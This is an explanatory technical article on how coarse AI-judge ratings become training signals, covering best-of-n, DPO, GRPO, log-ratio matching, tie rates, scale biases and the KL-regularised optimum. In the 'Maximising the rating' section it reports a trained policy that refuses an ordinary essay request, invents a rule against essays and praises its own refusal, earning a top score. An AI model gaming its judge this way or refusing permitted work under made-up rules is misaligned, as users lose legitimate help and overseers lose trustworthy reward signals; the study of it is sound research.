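# Training language models on the coarse ratings of AI judges: ties, compressed scales, biases and the link between scores and log-ratios

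## How an AI judge's rating becomes a training target

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers written by a language model, often the one in training. The grade is usually a whole number on a short scale, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Developers use these grades after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text from an enormous body of writing. At that point the model writes fluently but does not reliably do what users ask, so developers need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. At first, people graded the answers. Human graders are slow and expensive, and AI judges now do much of this work, especially for advice, essays and conversation, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

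On a short scale, two answers of different quality often get the same grade. Judges also react to things other than quality, such as the length of an answer. How much harm these problems do depends on how developers use the ratings in training, and they do so in four quite different ways.

### One prompt, four answers, four ratings

A real example is UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset that did a lot to spread the practice. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*ULTRAFEEDBACK*, 2024) collected 63,967 prompts, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each one, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate all 255,864 answers.

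In one prompt, a user asked for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. Falcon-40B-Instruct replied in two sentences, recommending the morning or afternoon and advising the user to ask a professional. GPT-4, which was also in the pool, recommended taking them with a meal containing healthy fats and added that mornings might be better for sleep. LLaMA2-70B-Chat wrote a greeting, a numbered list of four guidelines and several warnings. UltraLM-13B wrote three paragraphs, with an aside about large weekly doses.

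GPT-4 then read all four answers in a judging prompt that set out the criterion (here, how well each answer followed the instruction), a scale and an output format (a rating and short rationale for each answer). The scale ran from 1 (irrelevant) through 3 (partial compliance) and 4 (nearly there, with minor deviations) to 5 (meets every requirement). GPT-4 gave Falcon's answer a 3 for lack of detail and its own answer a 4 for much the same reason. The other two answers tied at 5.

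GPT-4 rated the answers in the same way for truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and Cui and colleagues averaged the four aspects into one score per answer. They showed GPT-4 the answers side by side to keep its standard steady across answers. They also had GPT-4 score each answer separately, with a single overall score from 1 to 10. A model trained on these overall scores predicted human preferences about as well as one trained on the averaged scores on three datasets, but worse on a fourth (62.0% against 65.2%). The two setups differed in both the side-by-side reading and the split into aspects, so either could be the cause.

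The rating format has barely changed since UltraFeedback. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains on integer ratings from 0 to 9. Its judging prompt puts precise execution of the instruction first and has a rule against answers crafted to win a high score. The judge in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and respect for the prompt's constraints. Nvidia combines individual scores with a comparison. The judge in its *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reads two answers at a time, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and adds a ranking score from 1 to 6 for how much better one is than the other. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies the same kind of judge to every pair of answers that the model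 samples for a prompt.

### What training changes

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiply these probabilities along an answer and the product is the probability of the whole answer. Researchers call the model in training the policy when they look at it this way, as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference policy. The log-ratio measures how far training has moved a particular answer y to a prompt x:

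log-ratio = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy. A log-ratio of 0 means the answer's probability has not changed. A log-ratio of 1.1, about the natural logarithm of 3, means the answer has become about three times as likely, and −1.1 means it has become about a third as likely.

Every training method needs a rule for turning ratings into probabilities, because a rating of 4 doesn't specify how probable an answer should be. To compare these rules, suppose from here on that a single policy wrote all four vitamin D answers.

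### Keeping the top-rated answers

The simplest rule, best-of-n fine-tuning, is to sample many answers and train the policy to imitate the one with the highest rating. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) sampled 200 answers to each of 50,000 new prompts per round and kept one answer per prompt. After ten rounds, a base model that started from only 9,000 human-labelled examples nearly matched Meta's Llama 3 Instruct (8.22 against 8.25, averaged over several benchmarks with GPT-4o as the grader).

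Only the highest ratings matter here. The vitamin D answers rated 3 and 4 are dropped, whether they were mediocre or dreadful, but the tie at 5 has to be broken. Ties are a bigger problem with 200 answers rated from 0 to 10, because several answers may all get a 9, as Yasunaga and colleagues point out. To avoid this, they averaged the numbers from 0 to 10, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it, which yields scores like 9.21.

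### Turning ratings into pairs

Four answers rated 3, 4, 5 and 5 form six pairs, five with a better and a worse answer and one tied. Cui and colleagues obtained 340,025 pairs from their ratings and used them, together with pairs from other datasets, to train a reward model, a network that maps any answer to a single number. They kept some of the information about the size of each gap by training the reward model to score the better answer higher by a larger margin when the ratings were further apart. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the average win rate of their 13-billion-parameter chat model on three benchmarks from 52.9% to 69.7%.

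*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that trains the policy without a reward model. Given a better and a worse answer, it raises the policy's log-ratio for the better one relative to the worse one. The update is large while the log-ratios rank the two answers in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the better answer's lead grows. The standard method uses only the order of the judge's ratings, so it treats a 5 against a 3 the same as a 5 against a 4.

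In early 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues combined this method with self-grading in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They had Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and then grade each answer three times. The judging prompt told the model to add one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on, up to a fifth for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. They averaged the three grades, which also removes some ties because the average can take sixteen values between 0 and 5 instead of six. The highest-rated and lowest-rated answers became a pair, which they discarded if the scores were equal. On the vitamin D ratings, this procedure would pair one of the 5s with the 3 and never use the 4.

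The first round of self-grading produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with GPT-4 as the grader, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. The scale showed an early problem, though, because so many examples in the judge's training data had a score of 4 that Yuan and colleagues discarded some. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) still builds on the same five-point prompt.

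### Maximising the rating

Reinforcement learning treats the rating as a reward, r(x, y), and looks for the policy whose answers earn the most of it. The usual objective has a brake:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence in the second term is the average log-ratio over answers the policy itself generates. It grows as the policy drifts from the reference policy, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

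Most current work pursues this goal with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in the original experiments and 8 in those of Liu and colleagues. The judge rates them, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (rating − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer if the answer's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability. The KL penalty is a separate term, outside the advantage.

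The vitamin D ratings have a mean of 4.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so the advantages are −1.51 for the 3, −0.30 for the 4 and +0.90 for each of the 5s. GPT-4's answer, which the judge found nearly there, becomes less likely, because in this company a 4 is below average. (The figures shift a little with the formula for the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four under the root gives −1.31, −0.26 and +0.78. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect how informative the estimate is.)

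Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, the distance between ratings has no effect when a judge uses only two values within a group. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 5 and ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 produce the same advantages, −0.58 for each of the first three answers and +1.73 for the fourth. If all the ratings are equal, every advantage is zero (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero), and the policy learns nothing from the group. For this reason, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports two figures for a judge in training, the share of answer pairs within a group that tie and the share of groups in which every answer ties.

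Training a policy to maximise a judge's rating pushes it towards the top of the scale, even if the answers rated there are bad. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the ratings of a small judge, which had learned from the ratings of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. They left out the KL penalty because they had found no benefit from it. In one example, a user asks for a 350-word essay on habits for success. The trained policy refuses, cites an invented rule against writing essays, and appends a note praising the refusal. The larger judge rated this response 9 out of 9. Restoring the penalty may not be enough to prevent this. In a separate test with a judge that gave its ratings without reasoning first, they tried four values of β from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policies exploited the judge in much the same way at all of them.

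### Matching the rating

Maximising a rating and matching it are different goals. Maximising makes the highest-rated answers as likely as possible. Matching gives every answer a target log-ratio that depends on its rating, so an answer rated 5 should become more likely by a specific amount. A policy that overshoots its target is as wrong as one that falls short.

The two goals do meet at one point. As Rafailov and colleagues show, building on earlier work, the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and in that solution

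log-ratio = r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) depends only on the prompt and makes the policy's probabilities add up to one. Suppose the four vitamin D answers are the only possible ones, the reference policy gives each of them 25%, and β is 1. The best policy then gives about 5% to the answer rated 3, 15% to the one rated 4 and 40% to each of the two rated 5. Without the penalty (β = 0), any policy that never produces the 3 or the 4 is optimal, even one that always gives the same answer. So a maximiser with a penalty would reach the same policy that matching targets if it could be trained all the way to the optimum. GRPO generally would not, even with a penalty, because its advantages are rescaled ratings and the scale changes from group to group.

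The fourth way of using ratings treats the equation as a regression problem. It computes the right-hand side for each answer and fits the policy's log-ratio to it with a squared error. The open Swiss language model Apertus was trained this way. For prompts on controversial topics, according to *Apertus* (2025), the judge Qwen3-32B was given a two-page charter of Swiss constitutional values and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The developers averaged the nine possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each, and then had the judge compare the five best answers in pairs to rank them.

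The regression used each answer's percentile rank, which was the share of ten answers from the reference policy that scored no higher than it did. If the four vitamin D answers served as their own reference set, their ranks would be 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1. Z(x) is hard to compute for raw ratings but has a simple known value for ranks, provided that ties are rare. However, ranks discard the distances between ratings too. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 5 and of 1, 1, 1, 5 again lead to the same targets, although with raw ratings the target gap in log-ratios would be four times as wide in the second case.

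In the Apertus experiments, this regression did about as well as direct preference optimisation for the 8-billion-parameter model and better for the 70-billion-parameter one. This is encouraging for matching as a method but weak evidence about judges, because a conventional reward model scored all the prompts on uncontroversial topics.

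## How judges use rating scales in practice

Every way of training on ratings depends on how the judge spreads them over the scale. Complaints about judges often conflate four patterns that can occur separately. A judge may use only a few of the available values, rate most answers near the top, or avoid both ends and rate towards the middle. Its ratings may also rise too slowly with quality, so that answers that deserve ratings two points apart get ratings one point apart.

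The table shows four made-up judges rating six answers that deserve 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. The slope is how much the best-fitting straight line rises, in rating points, for each extra point an answer deserves.

| Pattern | Ratings given | Tied pairs (of 15) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering on a few values | 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 3 | 1.14 |
| Bunching near the top | 4, 6, 8, 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 0.63 |
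| Pull towards the middle | 2, 2, 4, 6, 8, 8 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Shrunken slope | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 0.50 |

The judge with the shallowest slope produces no ties, and the judge whose ratings cluster has a slope above 1. Ties hurt every training method, but the effect of a shallow slope depends on the method. A slope of one half has no effect in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, or in methods that use only the order of the ratings. If a policy has to match raw ratings, however, it halves every target gap in log-ratios. When a judge marks every answer one point down, the group mean or the normaliser cancels the shift, so it is harmless in all these cases unless it pushes answers to the bottom of the scale, where they tie.

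### Few values, many ties

The effective number of levels measures how much a judge's ratings cluster. It is one divided by the tie probability, the chance that two answers drawn at random have the same rating. It is a better measure than the number of different values the judge uses, because that number gives a value that appears twice in thousands of ratings as much weight as the most common one.

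Suppose a judge with a 1 to 10 scale gives 10% of answers a 6, 20% a 7, 40% an 8 and 30% a 9. Two random answers tie with probability 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.30. The judge uses four of the ten values, but its ratings tie as often as if it used about 1/0.30 = 3.3 values equally.

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) compares five judging formats while holding the answers and the judging criteria fixed. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) assessed 15,406 answers to 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts in every format. In three of the formats, the judge sees one answer at a time and accepts or rejects it, rates it from 1 to 5, or scores it from 0 to 100. In the other two, the judge compares each answer with the same fixed opponent, or compares every pair of answers to a prompt once in a tournament. The judges gave their verdicts without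 reasoning first and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

The ranges below cover the three judges. The last column gives the share of prompts where the top-scored answer was also a top answer in UltraFeedback's original GPT-4 ratings. Picking answers at random would give a share of 36%.

| Format | Tie probability | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for first place | Agreement with GPT-4 on the best answer |
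|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Fixed opponent | 26–37% | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 4–7% | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

The 0 to 100 scale has twenty times as many values as the 1 to 5 scale but only two to three times as many effective levels. A second formula, based on Shannon entropy, gives rarely used values more weight and yields 9.1 to 12.4 effective levels for the 0 to 100 scale, so 7 to 12 is a fair summary. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values. Multiples of five made up 99.6% of DeepSeek's scores, 95.9% of Qwen's and 74.7% of Nemotron's. Four values, 85, 75, 45 and 65, accounted for 70% of DeepSeek's scores. Nemotron gave the most scores that weren't multiples of five but agreed least with GPT-4, so using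 such scores was not a sign of finer judgment.

Ties within a prompt are more common than the effective number of levels suggests. If a judge used eight values equally often and rated four answers independently, first place would be tied in 23% of prompts. On the 0 to 100 scale, it was tied in 40% to 47%, probably because answers to the same prompt get more similar ratings than answers picked from the whole pool. Ties may be even more common in training, where a policy's samples are rated against each other. Those samples are likely to be more alike than the UltraFeedback answers, which came from models of very mixed ability.

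The tournament produces the fewest ties, but it agrees with GPT-4 no better than the 1 to 5 scale does. This is partly because the judges favoured answers based on their position in the prompt, a bias covered in a later section.

Kendall's tau-b, a common measure of how well two rankings agree, hides the damage that ties do. It takes the number of pairs that the rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by a total that shrinks when there are ties, which raises the result for coarse formats. Suppose the true order of three answers is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b and rejects c. Tau-b is about 0.82, although a method that has to pick one answer would miss the best one half the time. Tau-a, which divides by the number of all pairs, is 0.67. In the experiment of Gondara and colleagues, accept-or-reject was the best format for two of the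 three judges by tau-b, but the worst for DeepSeek and Qwen by tau-a.

### Training on what each format selects

Gondara and colleagues then trained models on answers selected using DeepSeek's scores in each format. They kept the top-scoring answer to each prompt, breaking ties at random, and then kept the best 10%, 25% or 50% of those answers. For comparison, they also built sets of random answers and sets of the longest answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on every set and on the full pool, using three random seeds for each, which made 66 models. Four other judges compared each model's answers to 300 new prompts with the answers that GPT-4 had originally rated highest, reading each pair in both orders.

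At the 50% setting, models trained on answers chosen by 1 to 5 ratings beat models trained on random answers by 5 to 11 points of win rate, depending on the evaluating judge. When 0 to 100 scores were used to choose the answers, the gain was 4 to 9 points. Adjusting for the length and formatting of the models' answers changed these differences by less than two points.

The experiment did not establish a ranking of the formats, since no format beat another under more than one of the four judges. Accept-or-reject finished below the 1 to 5 scale in all 12 combinations of judge and selection rate, and below the 0 to 100 scale in 11 of them, as one would expect from its ties. But the four judges assessed the same trained models, so these are far from 12 independent results. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 to 5 points. Its confidence intervals exclude only differences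 larger than about 6 to 11 points, so one format could still be several points better than another.

The trained model also seemed not very sensitive to its data. Training on a random tenth of the prompts gave results within two points of training on all 15,406 answers. At the 10% setting, the sets chosen by two different formats overlapped by only 2% on average, but the resulting models were about equally good. Perhaps many different selections are good enough for a 4-billion-parameter model that imitates them once. GRPO is a harder test because it queries the judge at every step.

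All these tie rates also depend on greedy decoding. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, as Yasunaga and colleagues did, would break most of the ties, even for accept-or-reject ratings.

### Round numbers, odd boundaries and reversed scales

Older models shared this preference for round numbers. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) collected 64,000 ratings of news summaries from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 100. The models gave scores of 90 and 95 far more often than 92, with further peaks at 60, 70, 75, 80 and 85, and rarely scored anything below 60. Newer judges may use the lower range more, since 45 is one of DeepSeek's four most common scores, although the two studies used very different texts.

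Two studies from November 2026 suggest that a judge's rating depends on the numbers the prompt asks for as well as on the judge's opinion.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, kept the answers and criteria fixed and changed only the limits of the scale. They tried thirteen ranges in their main comparison, from 0 to 5 up to 0 to 1,000, along with unusual ones such as 0.74 to 1.48, and converted all the scores to a common scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini both wrote the answers and judged them. On the common scale, 14.2% of ratings differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0 to 5 scale.

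Further tests with even stranger limits suggest that converted ratings shift most when the score the judge uses as a top mark is well below the scale's maximum. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently as a top mark. But 7.0 is only 80% of the way up that scale, and 81.5% of the converted ratings differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0 to 100 scale. On an equally narrow scale from 6 to 7, only 16.0% differed by that much. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 also caused little trouble, because the judge's most common score, 2.0, is close to the maximum.

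The experiment suggests that the judge picks a familiar number before it works out where that number lies on the scale, though developers are unlikely to train a policy on ratings from 6.2 to 7.2. Explicitly telling the judge to give excellent answers the maximum rating cut the share of large shifts from 64.8% to 3.2% on maths problems, where excellent means correct. On the open-ended prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, the same instruction reduced the share only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

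Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the rating scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor, and then converted the ratings back. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same verdicts on both scales. Because a judge's ratings can vary even on the same scale, the study had each judge repeat its normal ratings and counted only the disagreement beyond that level. Reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of 35 cases (seven judges on five benchmarks).

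The size of the effect varies widely between models. On a set of news summaries, GPT-5.4 agreed with its own repeated ratings 86% of the time and with its reversed ratings 82% of the time. The figures were 98% and 81% for Gemma-4-31B, and 90% and 65% for GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini applied a different standard when the rating scale was reversed. In one check, its repeated ratings on the reversed scale agreed with each other 87% of the time, nearly as often as those on the normal scale, but ratings from the two scales matched only 65% of the time. If the judge had been making random errors because reversed scales are rare, its reversed ratings would also have disagreed with each other. Averaging the two directions brought the ratings slightly closer to human ones in 13 of 14 cases but required twice as many ratings. Some of that gain may come from averaging two ratings of any kind.

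### Top, middle and slope

Judges' ratings often bunch near the top of the scale, but this is hard to interpret because the answers may deserve high ratings. In the boundary experiments, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 78.9% of its ratings on the 0 to 5 scale. That limits it to at most 1.6 effective levels, however the other ratings are spread. But many of the tasks were maths and science questions with a definite answer, where a correct solution deserves full marks. On Arena-Hard the average rating was 97.4 out of 100, and without human scores it is impossible to tell how far the answers deserved it.

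Gondara and colleagues found 3.3 to 4.2 levels on a similar scale, compared with 1.6 here, so the number of levels must depend on more than the scale. The judges differ, and so do the answers, which came from a single capable model in one case and a mixed pool in the other. This is a concern for training a policy, because as the policy improves, more of its answers will reach the top value and the scale will separate them less.

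Testing whether a judge pulls ratings towards the middle requires answers of known quality at every level. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had several language models grade clock drawings, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment and grade from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). They sampled 100 drawings from each grade, except grade 0, for which they used 97.

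GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet gave scores even closer to the middle. Putting 30 graded example drawings in the prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy on the 5s from 22% to 52%, but on the 0s only from 35% to 41%.

Zhang and colleagues read this as a reluctance to give extreme grades, because GPT-5 did give a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. But that figure looks more like a sign that GPT-5 had difficulty telling a 4 from a 5. If it were merely sparing with 5s, most of the 5s it gave should have gone to drawings that deserved them, but slightly more went to drawings that deserved a 4.

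Some pull towards the middle is also unavoidable on any scale with ends, because a grader can only err upwards on a 0 and downwards on a 5. A fair test therefore needs another grader with the same constraint. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on graded drawings. Errors towards the middle made up 34.0% of GPT-5's grades and 25.6% of the image model's. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096). Its extra shrinkage was therefore slight, and the problem was concentrated at the ends of the scale.

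In essay grading, often cited as a case of compressed ratings, a judge that is simply harsh can produce much the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested several judges on essays by learners of English, which people had graded from 1 to 5 on several criteria. People gave a 4 or 5 in 36.3% of cases. Three inexpensive language models and two versions of Jev, a classifier that picks a level without writing text, each did so in at most 4.2% of cases. Their grades matched the human ones 13% to 30% of the time, whereas a single human grader matched the average of the others 51% of the time.

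These figures could come from a judge that marks every essay one level down or from one that squeezes all the essays into 2s and 3s. Rao and Callison-Burch report the first kind of error, with the judge's average grade below the human average. They suspect that the human graders followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but call this explanation exploratory. For training, it matters whether the judge also compressed the scale, because compression creates ties, while a constant shift cancels out among answers to the same prompt.

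### Which scale agrees best with people

Recent studies differ on which rating scale works best for AI judges. Stureborg and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's ratings tracked expert rankings best on a 1 to 10 scale, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.43, against 0.38 for 1 to 100 and 0.34 for 1 to 5. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, got the best agreement on a 0 to 5 scale and the worst on 0 to 10. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that fine scales (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) did slightly better than 1 to 7 and −3 to 3.

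Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured. Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100). They measured absolute agreement, so a judge that ranked every item correctly but scored all of them a point too high would show lower agreement. The students and the models both changed scales, so either group could have caused a worse result on 0 to 10. Because both groups could use fractions on every scale, the study compares numerical ranges and provides little evidence about how many levels a judge should have.

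Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate about 1,000 sentences for sentiment or toxicity on four scales. They converted the ratings to a 1 to 7 scale and compared them with a single set of human ratings made on that scale. The average error was 0.44 points on the fine scales and 0.55 on the coarse ones. But the human scores had decimals because they were averages over ten or fifteen people. A perfect judge restricted to whole numbers would miss such averages by about a quarter of a point, so rounding alone could explain much of the gap. The models also rated toxicity too high on the −3 to 3 scale, probably because its midpoint of 0 reads as "neutral".

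For training, a scale should put answers to the same prompt in the right order. The within-prompt results of Gondara and colleagues are the most direct evidence on this. Among the formats that rate one answer at a time, the 0 to 100 scale came first for all three judges. However, these results measure agreement with GPT-4, and a judge may agree with another language model for reasons that have little to do with quality.

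### How much is the scale and how much is the judge?

Gondara and colleagues found that the rating format accounts for 97% of the variation in tie probability across their 15 combinations of format and judge, while the judge accounts for 0.4%. They point out that part of the format's effect is unavoidable, because ratings with five possible values must tie at least 20% of the time. Once they subtract the minimum tie rate, the format's share falls to 54%, and 41% comes from effects specific to particular combinations of judge and format. They ran each combination only once, so these effects cannot be separated from noise.

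A sample of three judges can also miss an unusual one. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had 26 language models grade the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same prompt and a scale from 0 to 10 in half points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nine answers a 3.5 and the other six a 7.5, which comes to 1.9 effective levels. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro had between 4.4 and 5.5.

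Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe Haiku's grades as a pass/fail split. The exam's rules may have contributed to this split. A grader first chooses one of eight tiers and then a score within that tier's range, and 3.5 and 7.5 are the midpoints of the ranges 2 to 5 and 7 to 8. When Haiku graded all 150 answers in the study, it also gave a handful of 1.5s and 5.5s, which are midpoints too. Haiku may therefore have chosen a tier and given its midpoint as the score. If so, both the scale and the judge contributed to the clustering, since the other models used the same tiers and most did not grade this way.

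Where ratings fall on the scale seems to depend more on the judge. In the essay study, Perplexity's Decider, an open model fine-tuned to return probabilities over the levels, graded the same essays on the same criteria as the harsh judges. It matched the human grades up to 51% of the time, about as well as a human grader. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the choice of model affected ratings more than the scale or the prompt did. Judges also vary widely in how sensitive they are to the scale's limits. When Kim and colleagues replaced a scale of 0 to 5 with one of 0.74 to 1.48, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's ratings moved by more than 10 points out of 100, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

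On this evidence, the length of the scale sets a rough limit on how finely a judge can rate. How much of the scale is used, and which part, depends on the judge and on the answers being rated, which Gondara and colleagues held fixed.

Separating the three would take an experiment with a dozen or more judges, including small ones, each rating several pools of answers on several scales. Each combination would need repeated runs to distinguish a judge's reaction to a particular scale from noise. The answers would need human grades spread evenly over the levels, like those of the clock drawings, and each prompt would need several answers. The analysis should report ties within prompts, average shift and slope separately.

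Another useful test would be to have each judge compare the answers it had scored equally, in both orders, and to check its choices against the human grades. If it usually picked the better answer, it could detect a difference that its scores didn't show. A longer scale would probably not help a judge that did no better than chance.

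## What a policy becomes when it matches a coarse rating exactly

The policy learns only from the ratings, even if the judge could tell its tied answers apart. To see which policy the ratings imply, suppose training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. That optimum is also the target of matching.

### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt x, the objective is a sum over all possible answers y:

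Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Adding a little probability to one answer changes this sum at the rate r(x, y) − β · log-ratio − β. At the optimum, the rate must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving some probability from an answer with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the policy. So r(x, y) − β · log-ratio equals the same constant c for every answer, which means

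log-ratio = ( r(x, y) − c ) / β

Taking exponentials, and choosing c so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where the normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all answers. The constant c is β · log Z(x), and it works as a break-even rating. Answers rated above it become more likely and answers rated below it become less likely.

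*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that no other policy does as well as π*. For any policy π, the objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum, and any improvement in the objective reduces the policy's KL divergence from π*.

### What changes on a scale with K levels

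Let p_k be the probability that an answer from the reference policy earns the rating k. All answers with that rating get the same factor, so the optimal policy earns the rating k with probability

q_k = p_k · exp(k/β) / [ p_1 · exp(1/β) + … + p_K · exp(K/β) ]

The denominator is Z(x) again, now with K terms instead of one for every possible text. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, suggest estimating the p_k on scales with fewer than about ten values by counting the ratings of sampled answers. (Other methods avoid the calculation, and Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UNA*, simply treat Z(x) as 1.)

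GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two answers with the same rating keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. The optimal policy in effect draws a rating level from the new probabilities, then writes an answer at that level as the reference policy would. A five-level judge therefore affects only the probabilities of the five levels for each prompt, and since these add up to one, four are free. If the reference policy's answers rated 5 are usually padded and occasionally superb, the trained policy's will be too, in the same proportions.

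Each extra point on the scale multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/β). On UltraFeedback's scale, for example, the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 multiply the odds by the same factor, even if the first is a much bigger improvement. The formula uses the ratings as given, so a developer who wants a different spacing has to choose it.

The factor grows very quickly as β shrinks, from 2.7 at β = 1 to 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at β = 0.001, a commonly used value, a reward difference of just 0.1 makes one answer more than 10^43 times as likely as another that started out equally likely. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to its top-rated answers. If the reference policy sometimes earns a 5, a five-level scale then works like a two-level one, because only whether an answer gets a 5 matters.

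### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy's answers to a prompt receive ratings of 1 to 5 with probabilities 0.02, 0.08, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20. The table gives the optimal policy for three values of β.

| Policy | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Mean rating | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.200 | 3.73 | – |
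| β = 2 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.157 | 0.466 | 0.342 | 4.11 | 3.93 |
| β = 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.084 | 0.410 | 0.495 | 4.39 | 4.09 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.229 | 0.753 | 4.73 | 4.34 |

Answers rated 5 grow from 20% of all answers to about 50% when β = 1 and about 75% when β = 0.5. The share of answers rated 4 rises slightly when β = 2 but falls when β = 1, because the break-even rating is then above 4.

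Now suppose only two answers are rated 5, with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05 under the reference policy, so their odds are 3 to 1. Their probabilities rise to 0.37 and 0.12 with β = 1, and to 0.56 and 0.19 with β = 0.5, but the odds stay at 3 to 1. Even in the limit as β approaches zero, the policy gives the first answer three times out of four.

A rare answer with a high rating can also remain less likely than a common one with a lower rating. If the reference policy writes a particular answer rated 4 twenty times as often as one rated 5, the answer rated 5 becomes more likely only when β is below 1/log(20), or about 0.33.

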